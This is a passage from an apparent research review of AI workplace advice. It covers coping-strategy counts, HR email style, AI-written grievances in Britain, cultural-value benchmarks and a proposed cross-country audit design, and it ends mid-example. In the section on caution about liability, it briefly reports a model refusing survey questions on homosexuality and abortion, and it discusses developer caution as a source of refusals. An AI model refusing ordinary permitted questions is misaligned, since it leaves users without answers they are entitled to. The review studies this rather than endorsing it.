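The third conflict already implies a large employer, so a reply that treats the user as working for one doesn't show that the model assumes this by default. The last conflict would make a better test, because it could also happen in a small business such as a bakery. A reply that suggested looking at other teams, which Cloverleaf lists among the ways models raised leaving, would then be evidence that the model assumes a larger employer.

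A longer answer is more likely to include any given routine. *Empathy on Demand* (Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand, 2026) compared 3,652 replies to people who had received abusive messages online. Four models offered an average of 5.6 coping strategies per reply, while laypeople and mental health professionals together averaged 1.3. Active strategies, such as confronting the harasser, reporting them or seeking support, made up 65% of the models' suggestions, 44% of the professionals' and 26% of the laypeople's. The laypeople mostly suggested ignoring or blocking the sender.

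Suppose that one strategy in ten is to report the problem, whoever gives the advice, and that each strategy is independent of the others. A reply with *n* strategies then mentions reporting with probability

$$1 - 0.9^{n}.$$

If each suggested strategy independently had a 10% chance of mentioning HR, a human adviser who offered 1.3 strategies per reply would mention it in about 13% of replies, and a model that offered 5.6 would mention it in about 45%. A model could therefore mention HR three times as often as a human adviser without favouring it any more than the human does. A fair comparison would also record where HR came in the list and whether the answer depended on it.

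### Does self-protective advice harm employees or protect them?

Cloverleaf, which sells relationship-focused coaching, considers the models' advice harmful. In the two conflicts that portrayed a boss unfavourably, 27 of 30 replies presented leaving the job as a legitimate option, and every model did so at least once. Only three of the 638 pieces of advice encouraged the user to invest in the relationship. Cloverleaf concludes that models drive colleagues apart and recommends the kind of coaching it offers.

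Cloverleaf's figures support a milder conclusion. It describes the other 635 pieces of advice as being about winning, surviving or managing the situation. But these include suggestions it classes as "diagnostic", such as asking what the other person meant or finding out what constraints they face, which many people would call a good first step towards repairing a relationship. The reviewers' scores also conflict with the count. Reviewers rated nine of the 75 replies (12%) as encouraging genuine investment in the relationship, but the separate count found only three pieces of such advice in all the replies.

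The test also favoured repair, because Cloverleaf wrote every conflict so that the other person was well-meaning and competent. The model saw only an angry employee's account, and an employee with a bullying manager could have sent much the same messages. Advice to be open and vulnerable with the manager could be dangerous for that employee, while dated notes could later support a complaint. The employee also has more to lose from a wrong guess, because a manager can usually affect an employee's pay, duties and job security, and the employee can do little in return.

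Whether protective advice is sensible depends on what it costs if the manager turns out to mean well. Let *q* be the probability that the manager is acting in bad faith, *B* the benefit of the advice in that case, and *C* its cost if the manager is well-meaning. Following the advice is worthwhile when *qB* is greater than (1 − *q*)*C*, which means when

$$q > \frac{C}{B + C}.$$

Keeping private notes has little downside. If the benefit when a manager is acting in bad faith is nine times the harm when the manager isn't, notes are worth keeping once the chance of bad faith exceeds 10%. Withdrawing from one-to-one meetings, which one reply recommended, could seriously damage a relationship with a well-meaning manager. If the benefit and harm are equal, withdrawing makes sense only when bad faith is more likely than not. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why it is a mistake to group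 record-keeping with withdrawal.

Advice to consider leaving falls somewhere between the two. Updating a CV takes an evening, and in a six-person firm whose owner is the problem, leaving may be the only remedy. Resigning is much riskier, because an employee who changes jobs in Britain or Germany usually has to build up the service needed for dismissal protection again. Cloverleaf counted replies that raised leaving as an option, even if they didn't recommend it.

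Cloverleaf's criticism is strongest where the models judged the manager. In the two conflicts where the user had least power, the reviewers found that 60% of replies framed the other person as the problem and 3% offered a genuinely more generous reading. One reply described a boss as showing "a classic sign of a manager who won't change". No adviser could know that from one side of a dispute, and a model can recommend keeping notes without blaming the manager.

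The models challenged users more when the user was the manager, and Cloverleaf takes this as evidence that the models side with whoever has less power. But only one of the five conflicts put the user in charge, and its story also differed from the others, so the test cannot separate the effect of power from the effect of the story.

The rubric also has no clear place for outside help. Cloverleaf's "tactical" category covers any advice that does not involve the other person, so a suggestion to consult a union or a works council would apparently count as tactical. A German employee who asked a council member to help settle the matter would be using a legal route to repair the relationship, but the rubric might give a model no credit for suggesting it.

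### Corporate tone and stakeholder messaging

Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, studied how models write as members of a company. They built HR Simulator, a game in which the player is an HR officer at a fictional technology company called NeuroGrid and solves problems by email. The five scenarios are:

- refusing a new engineer a private office
- settling a quarrel between two marketing employees
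- persuading a remote worker with a new baby to return to the office
- finding out why a senior engineer is unhappy with his team
- getting a major investor's son, recently laid off for poor performance, to reflect on his mistakes before a possible return

The study covers more than 600 emails written by people and models. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played the recipients and judged whether each email achieved its goal. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the emails from 1 to 7 for empathy and formality, and human checks agreed well with its scores.

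The models' emails clustered at high empathy and high formality. The human emails varied much more, and some were casual, cold or both. When models rewrote human emails, they moved them towards the same style, and the emails that started furthest from it changed most.

Nguyen and colleagues also asked one model, Qwen 3 30B, to rewrite model-written emails so that they scored 1 out of 7 on both scales. It failed until it was given examples of curt, informal emails written by people. Such emails were also very hard for the model to predict. Its perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, was 39.0 for curt human emails and 2.5 for curt model-written ones. Giving it examples lowered its perplexity for the human emails to 10.8. This was one fairly small model, so stronger models may do better.

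The game probably exaggerates the difference between people and models. Some of the human players' curtness came from annoyance at failing the game repeatedly, and they would presumably be more careful with a real colleague. The instructions for the private-office scenario asked for a "warm, professional email", which is close to asking for empathy and formality, but people and models had the same instructions, so this cannot explain why the people varied more.

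GPT-4o passed 23.5% of the attempts written by people, 48% of those by Qwen 3 and 54% of those by Kimi K2. Those two were the best model writers, and three other models, including GPT-4o, did about as well as people. In some scenarios, human drafts rewritten by a model did better than attempts by people or models alone. These rates measure what GPT-4o accepts, and a real employee might react differently to the same email.

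Other judges had different preferences. Smaller models tended to prefer blunt emails, and larger ones more tactful emails. In the private-office scenario, for example, only the smaller judges liked emails that reminded the engineer of his higher salary. Pairs of more capable judges agreed more, but even the strongest reached only about 0.5 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Even so, if models come to filter and summarise office email, people may start writing in whatever style the models favour.

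Models may recommend different procedures even when they sound alike. In a master's thesis, Dias gave eight scenarios about presenteeism (working while ill) to 119 HR managers and five AI tools, and found less variation among the tools than among the managers. By contrast, the models in the INSEAD test differed sharply over whether to escalate a problem.

HR Simulator specifies a corporate employer, so its results do not show that models assume one. The player is an HR officer, and the email that sets up the private-office scenario includes the phrase "we're a larger company" and mentions seven grades of staff and salaries in dollars. The results describe the style that models use in such a company. To find out whether models also use it elsewhere, Nguyen and colleagues could give the same models a request from a garage owner who has to tell five mechanics about Saturday shifts, and another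 that does not describe the employer.

The study also has little to do with stakeholder messaging in the strict sense, since four of its scenarios involve an email to one employee and the quarrel involves a single email to two. No published research appears to count how often models recommend separate messages for staff, customers and investors, for organisations of any size. Research on strategy advice does compare types of company, but it covers what a company should do, not how to announce it.

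### Long, legalistic grievances in Britain

British employers and their lawyers describe a similar formality in complaints that employees write with AI. Clyde & Co's *Grievances written using AI* (2026) describes complaints that read like legal claims and present routine problems as legal wrongs such as harassment. Churm's *Grievances Written By A Bot* (2026) reports formulaic grievances in the technology sector that are often far longer than the complaint warrants. The law firm Lewis Silkin adds that these grievances may cite irrelevant or invented cases, and that employers can struggle to tell the employee's real concerns from points the AI added.

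*Lawyers Say AI-driven Complaints Raise Unrealistic Hopes, Deepening Workplace Divides* (2025), a press release from the law firm Irwin Mitchell, reports the firm's poll of 200 HR professionals. In the poll, 60% suspected that AI had played a part in at least one grievance. The press release opens by presenting this suspicion as fact, stating that 60% of UK businesses had recently handled grievances generated by AI. The poll also found that 52% considered AI-drafted grievances harder to resolve, citing formal or legalistic language and a lack of personal context.

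The largest sample is in WorkNest's *Seven in ten employers report rise in AI-assisted grievances*. WorkNest, which sells HR and employment law support, polled 921 people during a webinar in July 2026, and 70% reported an increase in such grievances. People who attend such a webinar are probably more likely than other employers to have had trouble with grievances, so the figure may not hold for UK employers in general. WorkNest says AI-assisted grievances are often longer and more likely to refer to employment law, workplace policies and formal procedures. It also warns that AI can cite rules from other jurisdictions, which would be evidence of a wrong legal assumption, but it does not report how often this happens.

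*Grievances research 2026*, a survey of UK organisations by the HR information service Brightmine, found that 83.1% of HR professionals needed more time to understand the longer AI-written grievances. But 48.3% thought AI could help employees who were unsure how to raise a concern. Only 5.9% of organisations had guidelines on using AI to write a grievance. Mason (2026), who cites these figures in *Breaking the AI loop in grievances*, suggests that employers publish sample letters and a recommended length, and explain when an informal approach would be better.

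These accounts agree well enough to be credible about the style, even though most come from firms that advise employers or sell them support. They are weaker evidence that models assume a large company, because in Britain even small employers should have a grievance procedure. CMS's *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints* also describes longer complaints, sometimes with irrelevant or inaccurate material, in education, healthcare and the public sector, so the style is not specific to workplaces. Models may write every complaint this way, whoever receives it.

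### What employers do not see

Employers see only the complaints that employees file. They do not see the cases where an assistant suggested talking to the manager informally and the problem went away, or where the employee gave up or found another job. Suppose 1,000 employees ask one assistant about a problem at work, and it steers 10% of them towards a formal grievance. Another assistant has only 200 such users but steers 50% of them towards one. If everyone steered towards a grievance files one, a survey of employers would find 100 grievances from each assistant's users, despite the difference in how often the two assistants recommend them.

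Employers also have to guess which complaints involved AI. They look for length and legal language, among other signs, so they will probably miss a short, plain grievance written with AI. This makes AI-written grievances seem longer and more legalistic than they are on average. A rise in suspected cases could mean that more employees are using AI, that HR staff have become quicker to suspect it, or both.

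Even when a grievance is known to be written by AI, it does not show whether the employee or the assistant chose the procedure. An employee who types "write a formal grievance about my manager" has already chosen it, and the assistant supplies only the style. If the employee instead types "my manager keeps shouting at me" and ends up with a four-page grievance, the assistant has also given advice about procedure. The letter could be the same in both cases, so researchers would need the conversations, including those that never led to a complaint, to tell the cases apart.

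## How American is the assumed workplace culture, and where does it come from?

The values in models' workplace advice lean Western, but the evidence does not show that they are specifically American. Models answering in English do, however, apply American legal rules more often than any other country's. An assistant could tell an employee that employment is at-will, which is American law, and then suggest that the whole team agree on how to share credit, which would suit a Danish office at least as well. Evidence about values also cannot show whether a model's advice presupposes an HR department or a large employer.

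### Hofstede and GLOBE

Most research on models' values borrows a framework from the study of human cultures, and the two best known both began with studies of people at work. Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, compared surveys of IBM employees in different countries around 1970. His framework now scores each country on six dimensions: power distance (how far people accept unequal power), individualism, masculinity (valuing competition over care), uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence.

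GLOBE, a project that published its main results in 2004, surveyed middle managers in 62 societies. The project asked them separately how things are and how they should be, using nine dimensions, some of them close to Hofstede's. It sorted the societies into ten clusters, such as Nordic Europe, Southern Asia and Confucian Asia. The United States belongs to the Anglo cluster, along with Britain, Canada and Australia, so a model could always give Anglo answers without giving specifically American ones.

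### Ten answers to each dilemma

The largest test of this kind is *CCD-Bench* (2026), by Rahman and Salam. It contains 2,182 everyday dilemmas in seven areas of life, including work. Each dilemma comes with ten one-sentence answers, one for each GLOBE cluster, without cluster labels. Rahman and Salam asked 17 popular models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, to choose an answer and justify the choice. They rotated the order of the answers so that a tendency to pick the first one would not favour any cluster.

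A model that chose at random would pick each cluster 10% of the time. The table gives the averages across the 17 models.

| GLOBE cluster | Share of choices (%) |
|---|---|
| Nordic Europe | 20.2 |
| Germanic Europe | 12.4 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 11.5 |
| Anglo | 11.3 |
| Four other clusters, on average | 8.3 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 5.8 |
| Eastern Europe | 5.6 |

Every model chose the Nordic answer most often, from 16.1% of the time for Cohere's Command R to 30.6% for Claude 4 Sonnet. The Anglo share was barely above chance and slightly below the share for Sub-Saharan Africa. If models assumed American values as readily as they assume American law, they should have chosen the Anglo answer much more often.

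The results for work resemble the overall results. Models chose the Nordic answer in 20.6% of work dilemmas, compared with 23.9% for family and 15.6% for lifestyle. They chose Germanic answers more often for work than for other topics, and answers from the Middle East and North Africa least often. Rahman and Salam do not give the Anglo share for work, so a stronger Anglo preference there is still possible.

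Loyalty to one's group appeared in 38.2% of the models' justifications, performance in 37.1%, planning for the future in 35.0%, collective responsibility in 33.5% and assertiveness in only 5.2%. Rahman and Salam compare these figures with a chance level of 11%, or one in nine dimensions. That is too low, because 87.9% of the justifications cited at least two dimensions, so choosing dimensions at random would put each one at about 21% or more. The four most common dimensions are still well above that level, but by less than Rahman and Salam suggest.

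### Who wrote the Nordic answers?

OpenAI's o3 model wrote all the answers. For each dilemma, it received a description of GLOBE's ten clusters and produced ten answers at once. A general liking for o3's style cannot explain the Nordic result, because all ten answers share that style, but o3 may have made the Nordic answers more attractive than the others.

Suppose a dilemma is about a manager's bad decision, and the possible answers include "Discuss it openly and look for a solution everyone can support" and "Accept the decision out of respect for rank". A model trained to be helpful and conciliatory could easily prefer the first without any leaning towards Nordic countries. Someone from Egypt or Romania might have defended deference much more persuasively, perhaps by pointing out that a private word with the manager would do more good than a public argument. Five reviewers and a lead reviewer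 checked that each answer was reasonable for its cluster and different from the other nine, but they did not check that all ten were equally appealing.

The models' justifications give some reason to suspect that the wording of the answers influenced their choices. In GLOBE's surveys, the Nordic countries scored high on gender equality and low on in-group loyalty. But the models cited loyalty most often, and gender equality in only 5.7% of their justifications. This mismatch is only weak evidence, because the figures cover all the models' choices and a model can mention loyalty in order to give it less weight. To test the explanation directly, researchers could have people from each cluster write the answers, and have other people rate how appealing each one sounds before giving it to any model.

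The format also matters because a model had to choose one answer, so it could not reply that several were acceptable or ask where the user worked. Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, argue that cultural tests should let models write their own answers, as they do for real users. What a model writes for an employee who asks for help may not resemble any of o3's ten sentences.

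### Advice about a manager's mistake

In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to write advice on ten personal dilemmas. The prompts usually indicated where the user was from, through a country or a language. Two other models scored the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). On average, the replies were 0.76 points more individualist than a benchmark calculated from surveys in the user's country.

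On the one workplace dilemma, the replies instead scored 0.26 points below the benchmark. In that dilemma, an employee is certain that a manager's decision will waste resources, but open objections count as disrespectful in that workplace and can damage a career. Jeripity Venkata concludes that models give individualist advice about private life but deferential advice about work, and suggests that they learned this from HR guides and management forums.

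This conclusion is too strong. The published benchmarks for the dilemma average about 3.4, so a gap of −0.26 puts the models' advice at about 3.1, which is almost exactly balanced. The benchmark is also doubtful because it comes from question 71 of the World Values Survey, which in the wave used asks about confidence in the national government. That is a poor guide to how employees should treat a manager. The dilemma also includes a warning that speaking up could have bad consequences, which a sensible adviser in any country would take into account. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the models favour deference, and it provides no evidence of an American style.

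### How stable are these measurements?

A more general criticism is that models have no stable cultural values for a survey to measure. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. These changes should not matter, but they often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

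Khan and colleagues also asked models to judge pairs of cover letters that expressed opposite values. Asking for reasons before the rating had a very large effect on preferences about long-term thinking (0.770) and almost none on those about power distance (0.015). Those power distance preferences also changed little when the researchers altered the rating scale or the model's role. Power distance is the dimension closest to deference towards a boss, so the instability may be less serious for workplace hierarchy than for other values.

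Earlier research had found that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. In their final experiment, Khan and colleagues reproduced such a ranking when the model had to state a preference, but when they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time. CCD-Bench gave models no neutral option, so their preference for Nordic answers could be very slight even if it is consistent.

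Later studies answer part of this criticism. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested where 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi–Chinese developers fall on the Inglehart–Welzel map. The map uses ten survey questions to arrange countries along two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to self-expression. An earlier study had used the same test and placed five GPT models near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries, a group that includes Scandinavia. Two of the 12 models could not be placed because they refused too many questions. The other ten were all in the self-expressive half of the map, and their average position was close to that of the GPT models in the earlier study.

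The exact positions were much less reliable. A friendlier or more combative prompt could move a model by up to 2.4 units, about as far as the distance between some countries. For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

The ratio is the variation between repeated runs plus the variation between prompt wordings, divided by the spread between different models' average answers. In 49 of 117 cases (42%), the ratio was above 1, meaning the noise was larger than the differences between models.

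Models can share a leaning even when the ratio is high. If every model gives roughly the same Western answer, the differences between models are small and the ratio rises. Researchers can therefore be fairly confident that models lean Western as a group, but not that one model is more Danish and another more American. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) also found a Western-leaning default, which naming a country partly corrected.

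Even a perfectly stable survey score might not predict a model's advice, because such scores hardly predict what people do. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, collected value questionnaires from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and asked them which values mattered most in particular situations. The questionnaires correctly predicted which of two values a person would rank higher 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For a similar reason, *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends testing models with scenarios instead of survey questions.

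### What tuning adds

Developers build an assistant in stages, and any of them could introduce a cultural leaning. A base model first learns to predict a huge quantity of text. It then learns to imitate example answers in supervised fine-tuning. In preference tuning, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Comparing a base model with its tuned versions can show when a leaning appears.

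*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) is an early comparison of this kind, covering nine small open models. It measured how much more closely each model agreed with Americans than with people elsewhere, using 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. The table shows this difference in percentage points for Llama 2, before and after Meta turned it into a chat assistant.

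| Compared with | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The base model's answers agreed more with those of Nigerians than with those of Americans, but the chat model's answers agreed more with those of Americans. All the tuned models showed similar shifts. Tuning made the models' answers more Western but not more distinctively American, since it did not significantly change their agreement with Americans relative to Germans or Australians.

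Later research suggests that tuning pushes different models in different directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tested whether models favour a user's preferences or the norms of the surrounding culture. Tuning moved Llama strongly and Qwen slightly towards personal preferences, but moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards cultural norms. On politics, by contrast, *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which most tuned models leaned left and base models were closer to neutral.

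### Human preference ratings

Ryan and colleagues' study cannot confirm the popular explanation that models assume American workplace culture because American raters reward American-sounding answers. GPT-4 supplied the preference ratings for three of the study's four chat models. Only Llama 2 Chat used human ratings, and Meta never released the intermediate version needed to separate the effect of those ratings from that of the example answers. Ryan and colleagues also note that OpenAI's early raters were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia, so not all raters were American.

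Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, separated the stages by training Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models themselves. They measured whether the models' answers on topics such as immigration and climate change were supportive, opposed or neutral. Supervised fine-tuning changed these stances quickly. Training on one set of example answers raised a small Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points.

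Preference tuning with two widely used datasets, one of them rated by people, usually changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal, although one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. They attribute the generally small changes to the data, whose preferred and rejected answers differed mostly in style rather than values. When they created pairs with opposite values, one common method raised support for immigration by 53 points.

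People who compare answers seem to judge them mainly on quality. Yao and colleagues examined the reasons users gave for preferring one reply over another in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Helpfulness was mentioned by 55.7% and agreement with their values by 11.4%. A rater in Texas who prefers a clear answer about HR to a muddled one about works councils may therefore be rewarding the clarity.

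These experiments show that preference ratings can change a model's values, but that ordinary ratings often provide too weak a signal to do so. They do not test whether raters' nationality affects workplace advice. To test that, a developer would have to tune two copies of the same model on the same answers, one with ratings from Americans and the other with ratings from, say, Germans.

### Training text

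The most obvious candidate is the training text, since much of the English-language internet is American. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that early training has lasting effects. A reward model predicts which answers raters would prefer, and developers use it to tune other models. Christian and colleagues built reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma with identical preference data and settings. The Llama versions gave higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", and the Gemma versions gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "family".

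The base models already had the same difference. It narrowed when Christian and colleagues did preference training with about 77,000 comparisons, but it did not disappear. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and a pair of reward models that another team trained differently still showed a large gap after more than 630,000.

This experiment shows that the choice of base model matters, but not that national differences in the training text are the cause, because Llama and Gemma differ in many other ways. A preference for "freedom" over "love" is also only loosely related to American office culture.

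Other evidence on training text is correlational. *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model trained mainly on Western text was much more individualist than one trained mainly on Eastern text. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) found that reward models scored answers most consistently in the language that probably dominated their base model's training. In both studies, the models came from different developers and so differed in many ways besides their training text.

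Some results count against a simple version of the explanation that models get their culture from their training text. Nguyen and Ahmad found three Chinese Qwen models in the self-expressive half of their map, despite heavy training on Chinese text. AceGPT, a model adapted for Arabic, refused to answer the question about national pride, so it had no position on the map. When they filled in a middling answer as an illustration, its nearest neighbours were in East Asia and Eastern Europe. But they asked every question in English, and a Chinese model may draw on different text when the question is in Chinese. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would involve training two otherwise identical models on different proportions of American and, for example, Indian workplace text.

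### Caution about liability

Developers may also train assistants to be careful because they fear lawsuits or bad publicity. That would explain why models so often recommend lawyers, written records and official channels. It might also explain some refusals. For example, Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer Nguyen and Ahmad's questions about homosexuality and abortion in any of the 30 wordings.

A wish to avoid offending users would also produce this behaviour, as would raters who like careful answers. Ryan, Bhatia, Christian and their colleagues compared or changed training stages, data and methods, but not a developer's legal exposure, so the evidence is consistent with caution about liability but doesn't test it. A developer that changed its policy on legal advice while keeping the same underlying model would provide a useful natural experiment.

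Fear of liability is also a poor explanation for the American content of the advice. A company that sells an assistant worldwide takes a risk whenever the assistant presents American dismissal law to an Irish employee as if it applied everywhere. A cautious developer would want the assistant to say which country's law it is describing or ask which country the user works in.

### Models that learn from other models

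Many developers train new models on older models' answers or use older models as judges. These methods could spread the style or values of one widely used model to many others. When judging office emails, capable models already agree with one another more than weaker ones do. This spread could explain the agreement, but so could shared training text.

Bhatia and colleagues' experiment supports part of this explanation. Both of their fine-tuning datasets contained answers written by models. In WildChat, which records real users' conversations with an OpenAI chatbot, 72% of the relevant answers were neutral, and models trained on it became more neutral. In Alpaca, a set of model-generated instructions and answers, 67% were supportive, and models trained on it became more supportive. Stances can pass from one model's writing to another model. Human writing with the same stances would presumably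 have had the same effect, so the experiment does not show that it matters whether a model wrote the text.

In CCD-Bench, models from the same developer tended to choose similar answers, while the developer's country made little difference. The Chinese model Qwen answered more like Google's and OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek, also Chinese, answered more like Anthropic's and Meta's. Shared or copied training data could explain this, but Rahman and Salam did not test it.

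A reward model's preferences do not always pass to the model it trains. Ryan and colleagues examined the reward model for Starling, a chat assistant, which had been trained on GPT-4's ratings. They gave it 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and ranked countries by the scores it gave them as answers. For the countries that also appeared in a 2017 Gallup poll, the ranking was very close to Americans' own (a correlation of 0.93). But the Starling assistant's ranking stayed close to that of its base model. Ryan and colleagues suggest this is because questions about countries hardly came up during tuning. Requests for workplace advice are surely more common in tuning data than questions about flags, so a reward model's preferences would have more opportunity to influence the answers.

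## How can these assumptions be measured across countries and organisation sizes?

Researchers could measure a model's workplace assumptions by asking it the same question with and without details of the country and the employer, then counting the institutions each answer relies on. This design combines methods researchers have used for other questions, and the results in its worked examples are invented.

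### Rating answers against different users

The nearest general method is in *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024), which uses 3,580 questions that people had put to language models or that researchers use to test them. Three models all labelled 1,881 of these as needing more context. The models then wrote follow-up questions, such as one about the budget for a holiday in Switzerland, and a set of possible answers to each. People who checked a sample found about 76% of the follow-up questions important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic.

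Adding this context changed which model won more comparisons. When automated judges saw only the question and two answers, they preferred GPT-4o in 39% of comparisons and Gemini 1.5 Flash in 53%. When both the models and the judges had the context, GPT-4o won 68% and Gemini 32%. Human evaluators' preference also switched from Gemini to GPT-4o, but by smaller margins.

Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o answer questions without context to find out whom its default answers suited. Gemini 1.5 Pro then rated each answer's relevance to different kinds of user from 1 to 5. It rated the answers most relevant to people from Western cultures, people on middle to high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults. Human ratings of 25 questions per attribute correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and 0.28 for income, so the income result is the least reliable.

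In a further test, GPT-4o received the user's details before answering. It still served some users better than others, and the gaps were especially large between users who differed in gender, age group, or the length and detail they wanted. An assistant may therefore be given a fact about the user and still fail to adapt to it. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may adapt better.

Relevance ratings are too general for auditing workplace advice. If an answer to a German employee scores 3 out of 5, auditors cannot tell from the score whether the answer cited the wrong law or sent the employee to a department that does not exist. They therefore have to record which laws and institutions each answer assumes.

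### Writing neutral scenarios

The first step is to write short requests for help that do not reveal the country or the employer's size. Each vignette in Powdthavee's cross-language study has a situation, a trigger, a constraint and a decision. An advice audit can keep the first three and replace the decision with a question. One such request might read: "A colleague presented my work as their own last week. I raised it with them and they brushed it off. I want to keep working here. What should I do?"

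Every detail in a test message needs checking for hidden assumptions. One of Powdthavee's whistleblowing vignettes includes the sentence "Formal reporting channels exist." That was reasonable in a study of moral judgement, but in this audit it would supply the assumption being tested for. A useful check is whether the same message could plausibly come from both a bakery of six people and a manufacturer of 6,000. Messages that mention "my department" or "the promotion round" fail this check.

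Spelling and vocabulary also hint at the country. "Organisation" and "sacked" suggest Britain, while "organization" and "fired" suggest the United States. Researchers can avoid most such words and test the effect of the rest by running some scenarios in both spellings.

The set of prompts should include announcements as well as disputes, because disputes reveal little about how the model writes to stakeholders. A manager might write, "We are changing our opening hours next month. Can you help me tell people?" The researchers can then count the versions the model drafts and note who each one is for.

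Scenarios should ask models for advice rather than for agreement with a statement. *BiasLab* (2026) tests models' responses to propositions about work and HR, and notes that these responses do not show how a model behaves in a hiring process.

### Crossing country, size, language and role

In a crossed design, every setting of one factor appears with every setting of the others. The table shows an example with four countries and two languages.

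| Factor | Settings | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Country cue | None, or an implied or explicit cue for the US, Britain, Germany or India | 9 |
| Organisation size | Not stated, 6, 60 or 6,000 people | 4 |
| Language | English or German | 2 |
| Asker's role | Employee or manager | 2 |

Each scenario then has 9 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 144 versions. Sixty scenarios make 8,640 prompts, and five answers to each make 43,200 answers per model. A smaller audit could use only some versions of each scenario, chosen so that every pair of settings still occurs together.

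An explicit cue names the country, as in "I work in England", while an implied cue only suggests it, as in "I moved to Leeds for this job". The version without a cue should contain a sentence of similar length, such as "I moved house for this job", so that any change in the advice is not due to a longer prompt. No cue should mention a works council, a tribunal or an HR department.

The three sizes fall on different sides of the legal thresholds, which vary between countries. Testing each size in each country would show whether a model adjusts its advice to the local thresholds or gives all small firms the same advice.

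*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) is a precedent for combining factors on this scale. It tests cultural values using 224 combinations of seven themes, including work, four roles and eight values. The model is given the role, which is to advise someone, act for them, choose on their behalf or judge what they did. Changing the role affected the most sensitive of the 20 models about six times as much as the least sensitive.

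Didenko and colleagues also found that scores could move by more than 20% of the scale between conditions, even though the models' ranking stayed roughly the same. A single overall figure for "American bias" would therefore depend heavily on the mix of prompts. An audit of workplace advice should report a separate rate for each country, organisation size, language and role.

### Recording what each answer presupposes

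A codebook tells the people labelling the answers what to count. It needs separate entries for law, bodies, procedures and style.

| What to record | Counts as presupposed | Does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Law | "Your employment is at-will," with no country given | "Rules on dismissal differ between countries" |
| Body | "Report this to HR" | "If your employer has an HR department, you could ask there" |
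| Procedure | "File a formal grievance" | "Write down what happened" |
| Style | Separate drafts for staff, customers and investors | One short message for everyone |

The second example for "body" matters most in practice. An answer that mentions HR conditionally and offers an alternative still works for someone whose employer has no HR department. Labellers should therefore choose between "absent", "conditional" and "relied on". They should also copy out the words that led to the label so that others can check it.

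Annotators should also record which step an answer recommends first, since "talk to your manager, then try HR" is different advice from "go straight to HR". They should count the steps too, because longer answers mention more institutions by chance. Answers that ask for the country or the size of the firm need their own label, since asking is often the best response.

Two people should label a sample independently. Wang and Suresh drew their second labeller's sample from all 42 combinations of model, language and instruction, so that high agreement on easy English answers would not obscure poor agreement elsewhere. An audit of workplace advice would also need labellers who know the local institutions. Someone unfamiliar with Germany might think a *Betriebsrat* (works council) is a management committee.

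### Default rate, cue shift and misfit rate

Let *k* be one institution or procedure, such as an HR department. Its default rate is

$$D_k = \frac{\text{answers without a cue that presuppose } k}{\text{all answers without a cue}}.$$

The cue shift is the change in that share when the researchers add cue *c* and keep everything else the same:

$$S_k(c) = p_k(c) - D_k,$$

where $p_k(c)$ is the share of answers that presuppose *k* when the prompt contains the cue. Wang and Suresh's language gap has the same form, with the language changed instead of a stated fact.

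The misfit rate depends on a description of the user:

$$M = \frac{\text{answers that rely on an institution or rule the described user lacks}}{\text{all answers}}.$$

Researchers can leave the description out of the prompt to measure how often a default answer would fail a particular group of users, or include it to test whether the model fails them even when it has the facts.

A model can have a high default rate and a low misfit rate. Suppose a model answers 200 questions without cues and 160 of the answers rely on an HR department, so the default rate is 160 / 200 = 80%. The researchers have matched each question to a user whose details the model does not see. Of these users, 180 work for employers with an HR department and 20 work for small firms without one. If the model relies on HR equally often for both groups, 16 of the 20 users without an HR department get advice that relies on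 one, so the misfit rate is 16 / 200 = 8%.

If 100 of the 200 users worked for small firms, the same answers would have a misfit rate of 80 / 200 = 40%. A published misfit rate therefore means little without a description of the users. A company whose customers mostly work in large firms could honestly report a much lower rate than one that serves sole traders, even if their models behaved identically.

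A cue can also change the wording of the advice without changing the steps. In this second invented example, a model gives 100 answers without a cue and 100 answers to an employee who mentions working in a six-person Munich bakery with no HR department.

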